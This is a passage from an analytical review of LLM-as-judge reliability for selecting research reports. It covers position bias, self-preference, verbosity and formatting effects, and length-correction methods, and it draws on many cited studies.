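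Two of the six datasets used pairwise judging, with each pair shown in both orders. Mean accuracy was 0.578 on creative writing and 0.498 on systematic reviews in medicine, where the judges compared the insight of two texts. Insight is close to depth, so the second result is discouraging for using judges to select for depth. The reviews averaged about 4,800 tokens, and medicine may be unusually hard for a judge without specialist knowledge. Many verdicts also reversed when the two texts swapped places.

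Rubrics raised mean accuracy from 0.548 to 0.708 on reports from DeepResearch Bench and from 0.418 to 0.479 on the 640 reports that Chen and colleagues collected themselves. They lowered it on the medical reviews. References produced the best overall average, but much of their benefit came from a task in which the judge checks a final answer against the correct one. Supplying both was slightly worse than supplying a reference alone, and results for single models could be erratic. GPT-5.2's accuracy on the structure of scientific surveys rose from 0.42 to 0.72 with a rubric, but fell to 0.15 with both a rubric and a reference.

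### Finding the one sound report

*Time to REFLECT* uses 200 pairs, each made up of a report and a copy with one planted flaw, so which report is better doesn't depend on anyone's preference. One copy has two citation numbers swapped, and another names the wrong selenium compound. Judges scored the two versions separately and succeeded only if they gave the original a strictly higher score. The best judge, GPT-5.3-Codex, succeeded on 47.5% of the pairs, and GPT-5.4 on 38.0%.

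Most failures were presumably ties, since even random scores would put the original ahead nearly half the time. Scoring one passage at a time raised GPT-5.4's accuracy to 55.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 32.5% to 56.9%. The most accurate judges in the study compared the two versions directly and wrote out their reasoning, which also cost more.

The researchers then tested best-of-N selection, in which the original had to outscore four to seven flawed copies. Accuracy fell, though by less for finished reports than for records of the research process. Some drop is unavoidable, because the original loses if even one copy is mistakenly scored above it. Candidates in a real filter usually differ by much more than one sentence, so differences in their overall quality should be easier to detect. But such a filter will often miss a false claim or a misplaced citation in an otherwise good report.

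### When experts disagree about what is better

All of these accuracies assume that one report in each pair is better. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, asked five experts to rank reports on computer science questions. Each expert read three reports at a time, which took 45 to 50 minutes, and ranked them by personal preference, with ties allowed. Two experts ranked each set, and they agreed on 55.0% of the 600 pairs.

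In many of the disagreements, one expert chose a winner and the other called a tie. Hwang and colleagues write that agreement rises to 82.9% if these cases earn half credit. That can't be right as described, because half credit on the other 45% of pairs would add at most 22.5 points. Full credit would fit the figure, and would mean that the experts chose opposite winners in about 17% of pairs. Agreement was higher when the systems differed clearly in quality. A filter that chooses between several runs of one system is likely to compare reports that are closer in quality, where experts agree less often.

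The experts also valued different things. One expert's preferences most closely followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another gave more weight to whether the citations supported the claims. So a judge that agrees with one expert will sometimes disagree with the other.

The most important result for a filter that has to protect coverage is that a model's coverage scores had little to do with which report experts preferred. Hwang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash score each report's coverage against a list of key points. On 60 pairs in or near the experts' own fields, the report with the higher coverage score was the one the experts preferred only 25.0% of the time, with a rank correlation of zero. When the same experts rated coverage itself, agreement with the model rose to 58.3% and the rank correlation to 0.49, so the model's scores did measure something the experts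 recognised as coverage.

Coverage scores were more closely linked to overall preference in the larger set of 600 pairs, where the two matched 47.3% of the time, so the zero correlation probably understates the link. Even so, high agreement with people's overall preferences doesn't show that a judge can recognise the more complete report. Testing that requires asking people which report is more complete and comparing the judge's verdicts with their answers.

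Hwang and colleagues conclude that overall preferences are suitable for ranking systems but not for validating single qualities or verdicts on individual reports. Averaged over many questions, the model's combined score for six systems had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the experts' preferences, compared with 0.25 for individual reports. Averaging cancels some of the disagreement about particular reports, but a filter doesn't get that benefit because it evaluates each report separately.

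### When comparison strengthens a bias

Direct comparison makes small differences between two texts easier to see, including differences that should not matter. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of chatbot answers and rewrote the one the judge had rejected to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. They tested four open models from 2024. On average, the rewriting reversed about 35% of pairwise verdicts, but only 9% of those based on separate scores. The comparison assumes that rewriting did not change the quality of the answers, which is hard to guarantee for open questions.

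Another of their tests avoids that problem. The judges had to consider only whether an answer followed its formatting instructions, and both answers in each pair followed all of them, so the right verdict was a tie. When the judges scored each answer separately, the scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases. When they compared the two answers directly, they called a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases and usually favoured one style over the other.

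This complicates Landesberg's result that comparison helped mainly by removing ties. A judge that almost always picks a winner will find real differences that a coarse scale hides, but it will also pick a winner when there is no relevant difference. This may be harmless when choosing one report to deliver, because either would do, but it matters more when the filter supplies training data.

In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) found that the better format depends on the pair. They tested judges on ordinary answers from MT-Bench and on misleading pairs, in which the worse answer looks polished but doesn't follow the instruction. The table shows percent agreement with human labels.

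| Judge | Ordinary pairs, separate scores | Ordinary pairs, comparison | Misleading pairs, separate scores | Misleading pairs, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6 | 60.7 | 52.4 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.7 | 67.2 | 78.1 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 82.8 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o | 52.3 | 69.4 | 87.8 | 85.9 |

Pairwise comparison was more accurate on ordinary pairs for every judge and less accurate on misleading ones. The loss on misleading pairs shrank from 16 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2 for GPT-4o, so it may be even smaller for current models. However, these pairs were short answers, and a missed instruction is easier to overlook in a long report.

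Jeong and colleagues read the explanations behind 100 wrong verdicts on misleading pairs and found that in 64 of them the judge correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer but chose it anyway. Anyone who spot-checks a filter by reading its explanations should therefore check that the verdict follows from them.

To fix this, they have the judge analyse each answer separately before comparing the two. This raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on misleading pairs from 68.0% to 78.1%, but lowered it by about 3 points on ordinary pairs. GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed on either kind. The method needs an extra call for each text, but a filter can reuse the analysis whenever that text appears in a new pair.

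## Effects of order and authorship on the verdict

A pairwise judge's verdict can depend on where a report appears in the prompt and which model wrote it, though neither has any bearing on the report's quality. Judging each pair in both orders reveals the effect of position and cancels much of it. The effect of authorship is harder to isolate because rearranging the prompt cannot separate a text from its author's style.

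### Measuring position bias

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, tested 15 judges on 22 tasks for position bias, the tendency to favour a text because of its place in the prompt. They collected more than 150,000 judgements and used three measures:

- Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same text in both orders.
- Preference fairness gives the direction of the bias. It runs from −1 for a judge that always picks the text shown first to 1 for a judge that always picks the second, and 0 means no lean.
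- Repetition stability is how often a judge returns its most common verdict when it receives an identical prompt several times.

On MT-Bench, GPT-4o almost never changed its verdict when given an identical prompt (repetition stability 1.00), but it picked a different winner in about a quarter of pairs when the answers swapped places (consistency 0.76). Claude 3 Haiku was far less consistent on a set of software-development tasks (0.23) and strongly favoured the second answer.

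The direction of the bias varies by judge and by task. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in both orders 794 times, and whichever came first only once. In Brocai and Becker's *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), when swapping the texts reversed GPT-5.4-mini's verdict, the judge had favoured the first text in 97% of cases on school reading passages but in only 3% on student essays. An operator therefore can't measure the bias on one task and use it to correct verdicts on another.

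### Why repeating the call does not help

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers. They measured position bias as how far the first position's share of wins was from one half. On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B had a bias of 0.192, so one position won about 69% of the time. Its test-retest reliability, or agreement with itself across repeated runs, was 0.992. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a bias of 0.125 and a reliability of 0.988.

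The judges ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, so high agreement between runs is unsurprising. Ten runs with the reports in the same order would mostly repeat any bias toward the report in a given position. Koshkin and colleagues repeated each comparison in MaRGen to reduce noise, but repetition reduces that bias only if the order of the reports also changes.

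Other judges had almost no overall lean, with a bias of 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6. But a judge that reverses towards the first position as often as towards the second would also score zero, so the reversal rate matters too. Among the 16 judges with published reversal rates, the median was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers. Norman and colleagues switched off built-in reasoning where a model had it, so the models could behave differently in normal use.

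### Close candidates

Shi and colleagues found that judges were least consistent when the competing answers were close in quality, while the length of the texts made little difference. The first result follows partly from how they measured quality. They defined the quality gap as how far a model's win rate against a fixed baseline was from one half, and counted each inconsistent pair as half a win. If a judge reverses its verdict on every pair when the order is swapped, the measured gap is zero, however different the answers are. More generally, the gap can't exceed half the consistency, so a gap of 0.4 implies a consistency of at least 0.8.

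Brocai and Becker avoid this problem by using human ratings to measure the gap between texts. Their judges compared 200 reading passages that teachers had already compared for ease of understanding. GPT-5.4-mini picked the same text in both orders 66% of the time on the quarter of pairs closest in the teachers' ratings, and 96% of the time on the quarter farthest apart. Judges therefore do become less consistent when texts are closely matched, which is a problem for a filter that chooses between several runs of one system, since those reports are likely to be similar.

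### Reversals on long texts

Chen and colleagues measured reversals on LongJudgeBench's medical reviews and on its creative texts, which averaged about 3,500 tokens. A pair counts as reversed if the judge picked the text in the same position in both orders. The judges had no rubric or reference text.

| Judge | Reversed, creative writing | Reversed, medical reviews | Accuracy on the other creative pairs |
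|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7% | 48.9% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 45.6% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 55.6% | 55% |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.0% | 38.9% | 65% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 21.3% | 37.8% | 68% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.9% | 33.3% | 61% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 16.0% | 21.1% | 64% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.6% | 23.3% | 57% |

The last column is calculated from the published figures. A judge that reverses its verdict on a pair is right once and wrong once, so its accuracy on the other pairs can be worked out from its overall accuracy and its reversal rate. A low reversal rate doesn't make a judge accurate. Kimi K2.6 was the most consistent judge on creative writing, but it agreed with the experts on only 57% of the pairs it did not reverse. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reversed most of its verdicts but was right on 72% of the rest, although only about 100 pairs remained.

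Some reversals are ordinary indecision. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, give a way to tell when indecision can't be the whole explanation. Suppose a judge picks its preferred text with probability p each time, whatever the order. It reverses if it picks that text once and the other text once, which happens with probability

2p(1 − p).

Indecision alone should produce a rate of no more than 50%. The rates for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on creative writing are too high for indecision to be the only cause. GPT-5.2's 55.6% on medical reviews is less conclusive, because the test had only about 90 pairs and a margin of error of about 10 points. A rate below 50% could come from indecision, position bias or both.

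### What position bias does to a filter

Suppose a judge simply picks the first report in 40% of pairs and decides by content in the other 60%, where it is right 80% of the time. If the order is random, its accuracy is

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68.

The judge's advantage over guessing falls from 30 points to 18. In this simple model, the loss is the same whatever the judge rewards, so selection for depth and for coverage both weaken by 40%.

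Real judges lose most of their accuracy on close pairs. Brocai and Becker argue that this does little harm to a ranking, because swapping two texts of similar quality barely changes it. On the reading passages, Gemma 3 4B was consistent on only 22% of pairs, but its ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with the teachers' ranking. GPT-5.4-nano was consistent on 78% of pairs, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.69.

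That is a good argument for ranking 200 texts of widely varying quality. It is weaker for choosing among four similar reports, where most pairs may be close in quality. Reports of similar overall quality can also differ widely in coverage. A judge might rate a report that covers all eight facets of a question about as highly as one that analyses five of them in depth. If the order in which the judge sees them decides the verdict, overall quality suffers little, but the chosen report may omit three facets.

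A fixed order distorts the results more. With the same hypothetical judge, the first of two equally good reports wins 70% of the time. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) shows this effect in four-answer tournaments where the answer listed earlier always came first in the prompt. Nemotron chose the first-listed answer on 67.5% of prompts, while DeepSeek chose the last-listed on 44.6%. Without position bias, each position would have won about 25% of the time, because list order was almost unrelated to quality.

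If a judge favours one position and the operator always lists reports in the same order by source, the filter will favour one system and that system's usual balance of depth and coverage. When a filter compares each new draft with the current best and always lists the current best first, a judge that favours the first position will reject too many improvements, and one that favours the second will accept too many bad revisions.

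*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order of the criteria can also cause position bias when a prompt lists several. Swapping the reports does not correct this bias, so an operator who asks for both depth and coverage should also test the prompt with those two criteria reversed.

### What to do when the verdict reverses

If swapping the order of two reports reverses the verdict, the operator needs a rule for scoring the pair. The most common rule is to call a tie and give each report half a win. This cancels a pure preference for one position, but it also discards any real preference too weak to overcome the position effect.

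Reversed pairs can be discarded when the verdicts serve as training data. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, this rule would keep only 38% of the creative pairs. The remaining pairs probably differ widely in quality, so a model would be trained on few examples of close choices between depth and coverage.

A knockout tournament must advance one report from each pair. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) picks the winner at random when the judge's verdict changes with the order of the reports, which avoids favouring either position but can eliminate the more complete report.

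Judging the pair again makes sense only if the new call works differently from the earlier ones. In *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation* (2026), the judge makes an extra pass in which it answers the question itself, then compares both texts with its answer. The procedure changes the original verdict only if this pass confirms the change. This method suits questions with a definite answer better than an open request for a market analysis.

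Graded verdicts can settle some reversals without another call. *The Format is the Filter* treats each verdict as a margin in favour of the first text. If q is the judge's preference for report A over report B and b is its preference for the first position, then

margin with A first = q + b, and margin with B first = −q + b.

Suppose the judge prefers the first text by 3 points when A comes first and by 1 point when B comes first. Each text wins once, so counting wins gives a tie. Half the difference between the margins gives A's quality advantage, q = 1, so A is slightly better. Half their sum gives the position effect, b = 2, assuming it is equally strong in both orders. *TrustJudge* (2025) similarly adds up the judge's probabilities for each outcome across the two orders and calls a tie if the difference is small enough.

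*What Proves You Wrong* (2026) reports order-sensitive pairs separately, which seems sensible for any filter. If half the verdicts in a batch reverse when the order is swapped, the operator should know before trusting the selection.

### How researchers measure self-preference

Swapping the order of two texts can reveal a position effect because the texts stay the same while their positions change. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that comparisons alone can identify this effect, but can't separate a text's quality from the judge's bias towards a feature of that text. Style is one such feature, and it can partly reveal who wrote the text.

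Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own text more than its quality warrants. How often a judge picks its own text is a poor measure of this, because a model that writes the best answers should win often. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) instead compares different judges' rankings of the same answer. Eight recent models answered 620 clinical questions, and then each ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing the authors' names. For each answer, the researchers subtracted the rank its author gave it from the average rank the other seven judges gave it.

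Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. The difference was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94 places. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answer above a competitor's only 18.8% of the time, but still placed it 0.32 places higher than the other judges did. Claude Opus 5's difference of 0.97 places was close to the largest possible, because the other judges already ranked its answers about second on average.

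Comparing rankings of the same answer removes differences in quality, but it doesn't show which judge is right. A model may apply the same standard when it writes and when it judges, and that standard could be better or worse than the other judges'. The physicians' review that might settle this is incomplete.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, attribute most measured self-preference to uncertainty. A judge that answers a question badly may also be unable to tell which answer is better, so it will sometimes pick its own by chance. To test this, they replaced the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. On one set of general instructions, Qwen2.5-7B chose the inferior answer with an average probability of 37.6% when the answer was its own and about 33% when it came from another model. Only the 4.9-point difference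 counts as self-preference.

Uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the effect across the tests. The remainder grew with model size within the same family, reaching 11.9 points for Qwen2.5-32B, so better judges won't necessarily solve the problem.

### Familiar text

One proposed explanation for self-preference is that judges favour text with low perplexity, meaning text that is predictable to the judging model. A model's own writing tends to have low perplexity for that model.

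Awuni and colleagues tested this idea across four families of open models, and no judge saw its own answers. A judge from the same family as the author model raised an answer's share of support by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Judges assigned same-family text about twice the probability per token, and adding this difference to the statistical model reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This correlation may not be causal, because better writing could also be more predictable. The researchers measured probability only on the first 400 characters of each answer.

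Predictability does not fully explain the judge's preferences. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and a judge's preferences in a multilingual test. At the same perplexity, the judge still favoured English answers over Chinese ones.

An experiment without prose indirectly supports the idea that style matters. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose story elements from a fixed list and then score the selections. Without labels, self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for quality and strictness and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. But the label "your own selection" raised scores even when it was false, and a label naming another language model as the source lowered them. Filtering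 doesn't require showing the judge who wrote a report, so removing such labels is an easy precaution.

Self-preference can be much larger on short texts. In *Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz, 2026), four models made 8,000 blind comparisons of definitions from five dictionaries and from the models themselves. The largest self-preference was 73.3 percentage points, but style may count for more in a definition than in a 10,000-token report, because a definition contains little besides its wording.

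### Could self-preference narrow a pool of reports?

If every candidate comes from the same model as the judge, as in MaRGen, self-preference should benefit them all about equally and barely affect the choice. It matters more when the candidates come from several models, one of which is also the judge.

Suppose four models write equally good reports, and the judge's own report wins each comparison 56.7% of the time, in line with the average family effect that Awuni and colleagues measured. In a knockout tournament, that report has to win twice, which happens 32% of the time instead of 25%. If it won each comparison 80% of the time, it would win 64% of tournaments, so over many questions most of the kept reports would come from one model. If that model tended to leave out regulation, most of the kept reports would too, even if the discarded ones covered it well.

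No published study appears to have measured this narrowing in a pool of research reports by counting authors or comparing the facets covered before and after filtering. The nearest evidence is about individual verdicts. Awuni and colleagues found that 18.5% of pairwise outcomes changed when they replaced a balanced panel of judges with one that included a judge from the same model family as a candidate. Those changes could partly cancel out across a pool, so the figure doesn't measure lost variety.

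A panel of different models can reduce self-preference. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) combined each judge with two small models that had little self-preference and took a majority vote on pairs of résumés. This cut GPT-4o's measured bias from 82% to 30%.

Checklists don't remove self-preference either, because a model still has to decide whether a report satisfies each point. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that a majority vote across five model families significantly reduced self-preference for four of the five on coding tasks, but not for any individual family on instruction-following tasks. A judge could therefore overstate the coverage of its own reports as well as their depth.

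## Effects of length and apparent thoroughness

Pairwise judges often prefer the longer of two reports. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the extra words contain. Suppose a report covers five of a question's eight facets in 350 words each, and its writer adds 1,050 words. Covering the three missing facets at the same length would produce report A from the earlier three-report example. Expanding the existing five to 560 words each would produce report B. The writer could also pad the report by restating what it already says.

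A judge that always picks the longer text prefers all three versions to the original. This protects coverage in the first case and rewards depth in the second. It is clearly verbosity bias, the tendency to favour a longer or more elaborate text more than its content justifies, only in the third. Recording only how often the longer text wins doesn't distinguish these cases, which explains much of the disagreement between published results.

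### Padded and truncated answers

Soumik (2026), in another paper titled *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges between April and June 2025 on two sets of pairs. In 50 pairs, a model had expanded an answer without adding facts, so an unbiased judge would call a tie. The original answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. In another 25 pairs, a full answer of about 485 words was paired with a copy cut to about 40% of its length, so the longer answer was more complete.

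Each preference score in the table is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer (or Markdown) text minus the share in which it chose the other, so 0 means no overall preference.

| Judge | Preference for longer text, simple prompt | Preference for longer text, combined prompt | Complete answer chosen over truncated one | Preference for Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 88% | +0.40 |
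| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 100% | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 96% | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 100% | +0.68 |

With the simple prompt, Llama and the two Gemini models preferred padded text, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude leaned towards the shorter text. Claude's result of −0.12 is weak evidence of a preference, because it is a net difference of only six verdicts. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the intended expansion apparently came out shorter than the original, so the longer text was not the padded one.

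All five judges could recognise the more complete answer when the other had lost more than half its text. That is easier than noticing that a finished report never mentions one of eight facets, because a truncated answer stops abruptly.

With the combined prompt, the judges reasoned step by step, gave scores on five criteria, including completeness and depth of reasoning, and compared each pair in both orders. This raised Claude's agreement with people on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%, but also changed Claude's slight preference for shorter text into a slight preference for longer text. GPT-4o's preference shifted further toward longer text, and most of that shift appeared with step-by-step reasoning alone. Choosing a prompt by its overall agreement with people could therefore make the judge more susceptible to padding.

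Judging each pair in both orders doesn't remove a preference for length, since the longer text is longer in either position. Soumik also found that using both orders lowered accuracy on 200 pairs from LLMBar, a set in which many of the worse answers are superficially appealing. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 73.4% to 62.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 83.5% to 76.0%.

The drop comes from how Soumik scored reversals. When a judge's verdict changed with the order of the two answers, Soumik recorded a tie, which counted as an error because every LLMBar pair has a right answer. A judge that is right in only one order would score half a point on average from a single call, but it scores zero under this rule. A filter that awards half a win to each report would not lose accuracy this way. On MT-Bench, where people called 24% of the pairs ties, the same rule slightly raised agreement for all five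 judges.

### Elaboration and formatting

Judges that penalise obvious filler can still reward empty elaboration that sounds like substance. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* tested both kinds of padding with answers assembled from true and false statements. The researchers added an authoritative-sounding clause with no content to the statements in about half the answers. GPT-4o-mini preferred the elaborated answer in every pair with equal content, while obvious filler counted against an answer.

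The researchers then measured the effect on selection. Each pool held 30 answers, exactly five of them fully correct, and 15 judges compared every pair in both orders. The five correct answers should have had the best win records, but Llama-3.1-8B placed only 50% of them in the top five and GPT-4o-mini 56%. More comparisons did not help, because these judges consistently ranked answers partly by elaboration. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 found all five, although they judged only one to three pools each. The task also suited strong judges because the worse answers contained false statements, whereas a research report can be shallow or incomplete without containing any.

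Headings and lists can also make a report look thorough. Soumik presented the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, with headings, lists and bold text. Four of the five judges strongly preferred Markdown. On 30 of these pairs, two people, one of them Soumik, chose Markdown only 57% of the time, while the same four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The gap is large, though the human panel was very small.

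A heading for each facet helps a reader see what a report covers, but it also makes two sentences on a facet look like a full treatment. Soumik recommends putting all candidate reports in the same format before judging them, which removes this advantage without changing what the reports cover.

### Ordinary differences in length

Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?*, found a much larger effect of length without padding the answers. They studied systems that retrieve information from a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts) before answering. In one test, they compared two runs of the same system, LightRAG, on the same questions and removed the effect of answer order. The answers averaged about 200 tokens, and a difference of only 25 tokens could produce a win-rate gap of more than 50 points, which without ties means more than 75% against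 less than 25%.

This setup resembles a filter in one important way, because both candidates came from the same system. But the researchers did not hold the content constant. Although they describe the core contents as similar, 25 extra tokens are enough to add a useful fact. The figure therefore combines any verbosity bias with a possibly reasonable preference for more information. It also comes from short answers, and 25 extra tokens may not matter in a report of 10,000.

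GPT-4o-mini, the judge in Zeng and colleagues' main experiments, was also among the 21 judges for which Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict on MT-Bench (below 0.011). A likely reason is that MT-Bench compares answers from different models, which can differ widely in quality. Two runs of LightRAG are probably closer in quality, so length is more likely to decide the verdict.

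Studies of full research reports disagree too. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark of expert reports, compared length with average quality scores on 800 reports, 16 for each of 50 tasks. It found a correlation near zero overall and little association on most individual tasks. The per-task result matters because a judge that favoured long reports on some tasks and short ones on others could still show no overall correlation.

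In *RubricAtlas* (2026), by contrast, longer reports scored higher with both judges. Scores rose by 9.2 points per unit of log length with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and by 5.7 with GPT-6-luna. If the logarithm is natural, doubling a report's length corresponds to an increase of about 6 points with the first judge and about 4 with the second.

Some of that increase may be deserved. On the same task, the agents that read more pages tended to write longer reports (correlation 0.44), and more reading could have given them more to say. The Claude agent read about 50 pages per report and the Gemini agent about 5. Both studies scored reports individually, so neither shows how strongly length would affect a direct comparison.

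A more direct test is to add irrelevant or repeated text to finished reports and judge them again. *RubricAtlas* includes such a test, with padding that makes the reports 40% longer. An operator can do the same with a pairwise judge by comparing each report with its padded copy. Comparing the report with a second copy that adds a missing facet would show whether the judge also rewards real coverage.

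### Long reports that miss the central question

Some long reports contain plenty of information but little of what the user asked for. Chen and colleagues describe a request about using Gaussian, a chemistry program, to simulate an external electric field around a single-atom catalyst. The user did not know how the molecule would be oriented, so the main problem was choosing the field's direction. The report was about 12,000 tokens long and covered the program's commands, another program and other general topics, but only a few sentences addressed the field's direction.

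Qwen3-Max gave this report an overall score of 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. This shows that a strong judge can reward extensive background even when the answer isn't good. But a single report's score doesn't show that Qwen3-Max would have preferred it to a shorter report that solved the problem.

The extra text contained real information, so it was not padding in the ordinary sense. An unweighted checklist might also have rewarded it if most of the items concerned commands and software. A checklist would reflect what the user needed only if it gave the field's direction a high weight or made it mandatory.

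A similar effect appears in tests of judges that receive an image. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) separates a preference for length from a preference for answers that seem informative. It divides answer pairs by whether the more informative answer was also the correct one. The judges' accuracy was above 65% when the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, but fell to slightly above guessing when the researchers raised that share to 50%. A judge can therefore appear accurate on a test set mainly because the more informative answer is usually right.

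The same paper measures length bias as a judge's accuracy on pairs where the better text is longer minus its accuracy on pairs where the better text is shorter. If a judge is right 85% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second, its length bias is 25 points. This measure is more useful to an operator than the longer text's win rate, because a preference for length does no harm when the longer text is better. It requires a reliable label for the better text in each pair.

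Length can also affect judges' accuracy without favouring either candidate, though the kind of text seems to matter as much. Chen and colleagues sorted texts into four groups by length and tested four strong judges on each group. Accuracy generally fell with length on their own 640 research reports and on scientific surveys. It peaked in the second-shortest group on the reports from DeepResearch Bench, and did not fall with length on creative writing.

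### Desirability and information mass

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) propose in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that a judge's view of quality depends on two components, desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity. Information mass is the amount of information in an answer, which usually grows with length. They measure information mass with conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is given the question.

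In a test with GPT-4 as both writer and judge, pasting the same answer three times added length but no information, and the result lost to the original more often than it won. This suggests the judge did not choose on length alone. Asking the writer for more detail raised the win rate to 65.8%, and asking for a concise answer lowered it to 16.0%.

Information mass helps correct the idea that judges like length for its own sake, but it does not separate depth from coverage. Adding three new facets could raise it as much as analysing five existing ones at greater length. Unpredictable but irrelevant detail could also raise it, which the theory has to treat as a loss of desirability. Hu and colleagues raised GPT-4's win rate from 50.0% to 70.2% with their most successful prompt, which was to give a detailed answer that explored all dimensions of the topic with "accuracy and depth". There is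 no way to tell how much of the gain came from covering more and how much from explaining more.

### Correcting for length

The best-known correction comes from AlpacaEval, a test that compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what the win rate would be if both models wrote answers of equal length. In simplified notation, their regression is

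P(win) = logistic(m + g + k × tanh(d / s)),

where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). Here m is the model's general advantage over the baseline, g adjusts for the particular instruction, d is the difference in length, s is the standard deviation of such differences, and k is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function flattens out, so a very large difference in length counts for only slightly more than a large one.

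Setting d to zero after fitting the regression removes the length term. Suppose m + g is 0.2, k is 1 and an answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.76, and the predicted chance of winning is logistic(0.2 + 0.76), or 72%. Without the length term, it is logistic(0.2), or 55%. Averaging the corrected probabilities over all the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate.

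The correction made AlpacaEval much harder to manipulate. One GPT-4 model's ordinary win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on whether it was asked to be concise or detailed, but its corrected rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised AlpacaEval's correlation with model rankings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, from 0.94 to 0.98.

Correcting for length by regression did not remove the effect entirely. According to *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing a model's target length could still move its corrected win rate from 23% to 29%. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) describes a more basic problem. If a model always writes more than the baseline, the data contain no examples of how it performs at the baseline's length, so the regression has to extrapolate.

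Matching lengths avoids that guess. Hu and colleagues generated baseline answers in five length bands, each 200 words wide, then compared each answer with a baseline from the same band. They also collected human votes on both the original and the matched pairs. The table shows the win rates in percent.

| Type of answer | People, original pairs | GPT-4, original pairs | Length-controlled rate | People, matched pairs | GPT-4, matched pairs |
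|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

Hu and colleagues compare the length-controlled rates with people's votes on the original pairs and find gaps of up to 24 points. This is somewhat unfair, because the correction estimates what would happen at equal length, while the voters saw answers of unequal length. People's votes on matched pairs are a closer test. Against those votes, the largest gap falls to 9.5 points, with the correction still underrating the answers people liked best.

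The table also shows that people preferred detailed answers almost as strongly as GPT-4 did. Removing every effect of length would therefore remove part of what readers value.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* also suggests that correcting for length can help or harm, depending on how strongly length correlates with quality. On LLMBar pairs designed to make a worse answer look attractive, a correction for length and formatting, fitted using human labels, raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with human labels from 58% to 86% in one group. On machine-written summaries where longer ones tended to be better, correcting for length without human labels lowered the share of top summaries found from 52% to 43%. In simulations, the correction became harmful once the correlation between length and quality exceeded a threshold that ranged from 0.22 to 0.60, depending on the set-up.

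An operator therefore needs to know whether length tracks quality among the candidates. The paper suggests labelling a small set of pairs and using the correction only if the corrected verdicts agree with the labels at least as well as the uncorrected ones. With ten or more labelled pairs, this rule never enabled a correction where length was a legitimate sign of quality. But with 40 labels, it enabled the correction in only 59% of the cases where length was misleading. If the filter has to protect coverage, the labels should record which report is more complete, because using labels for overall preference could enable a correction that removes facets.

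### What equal length leaves open

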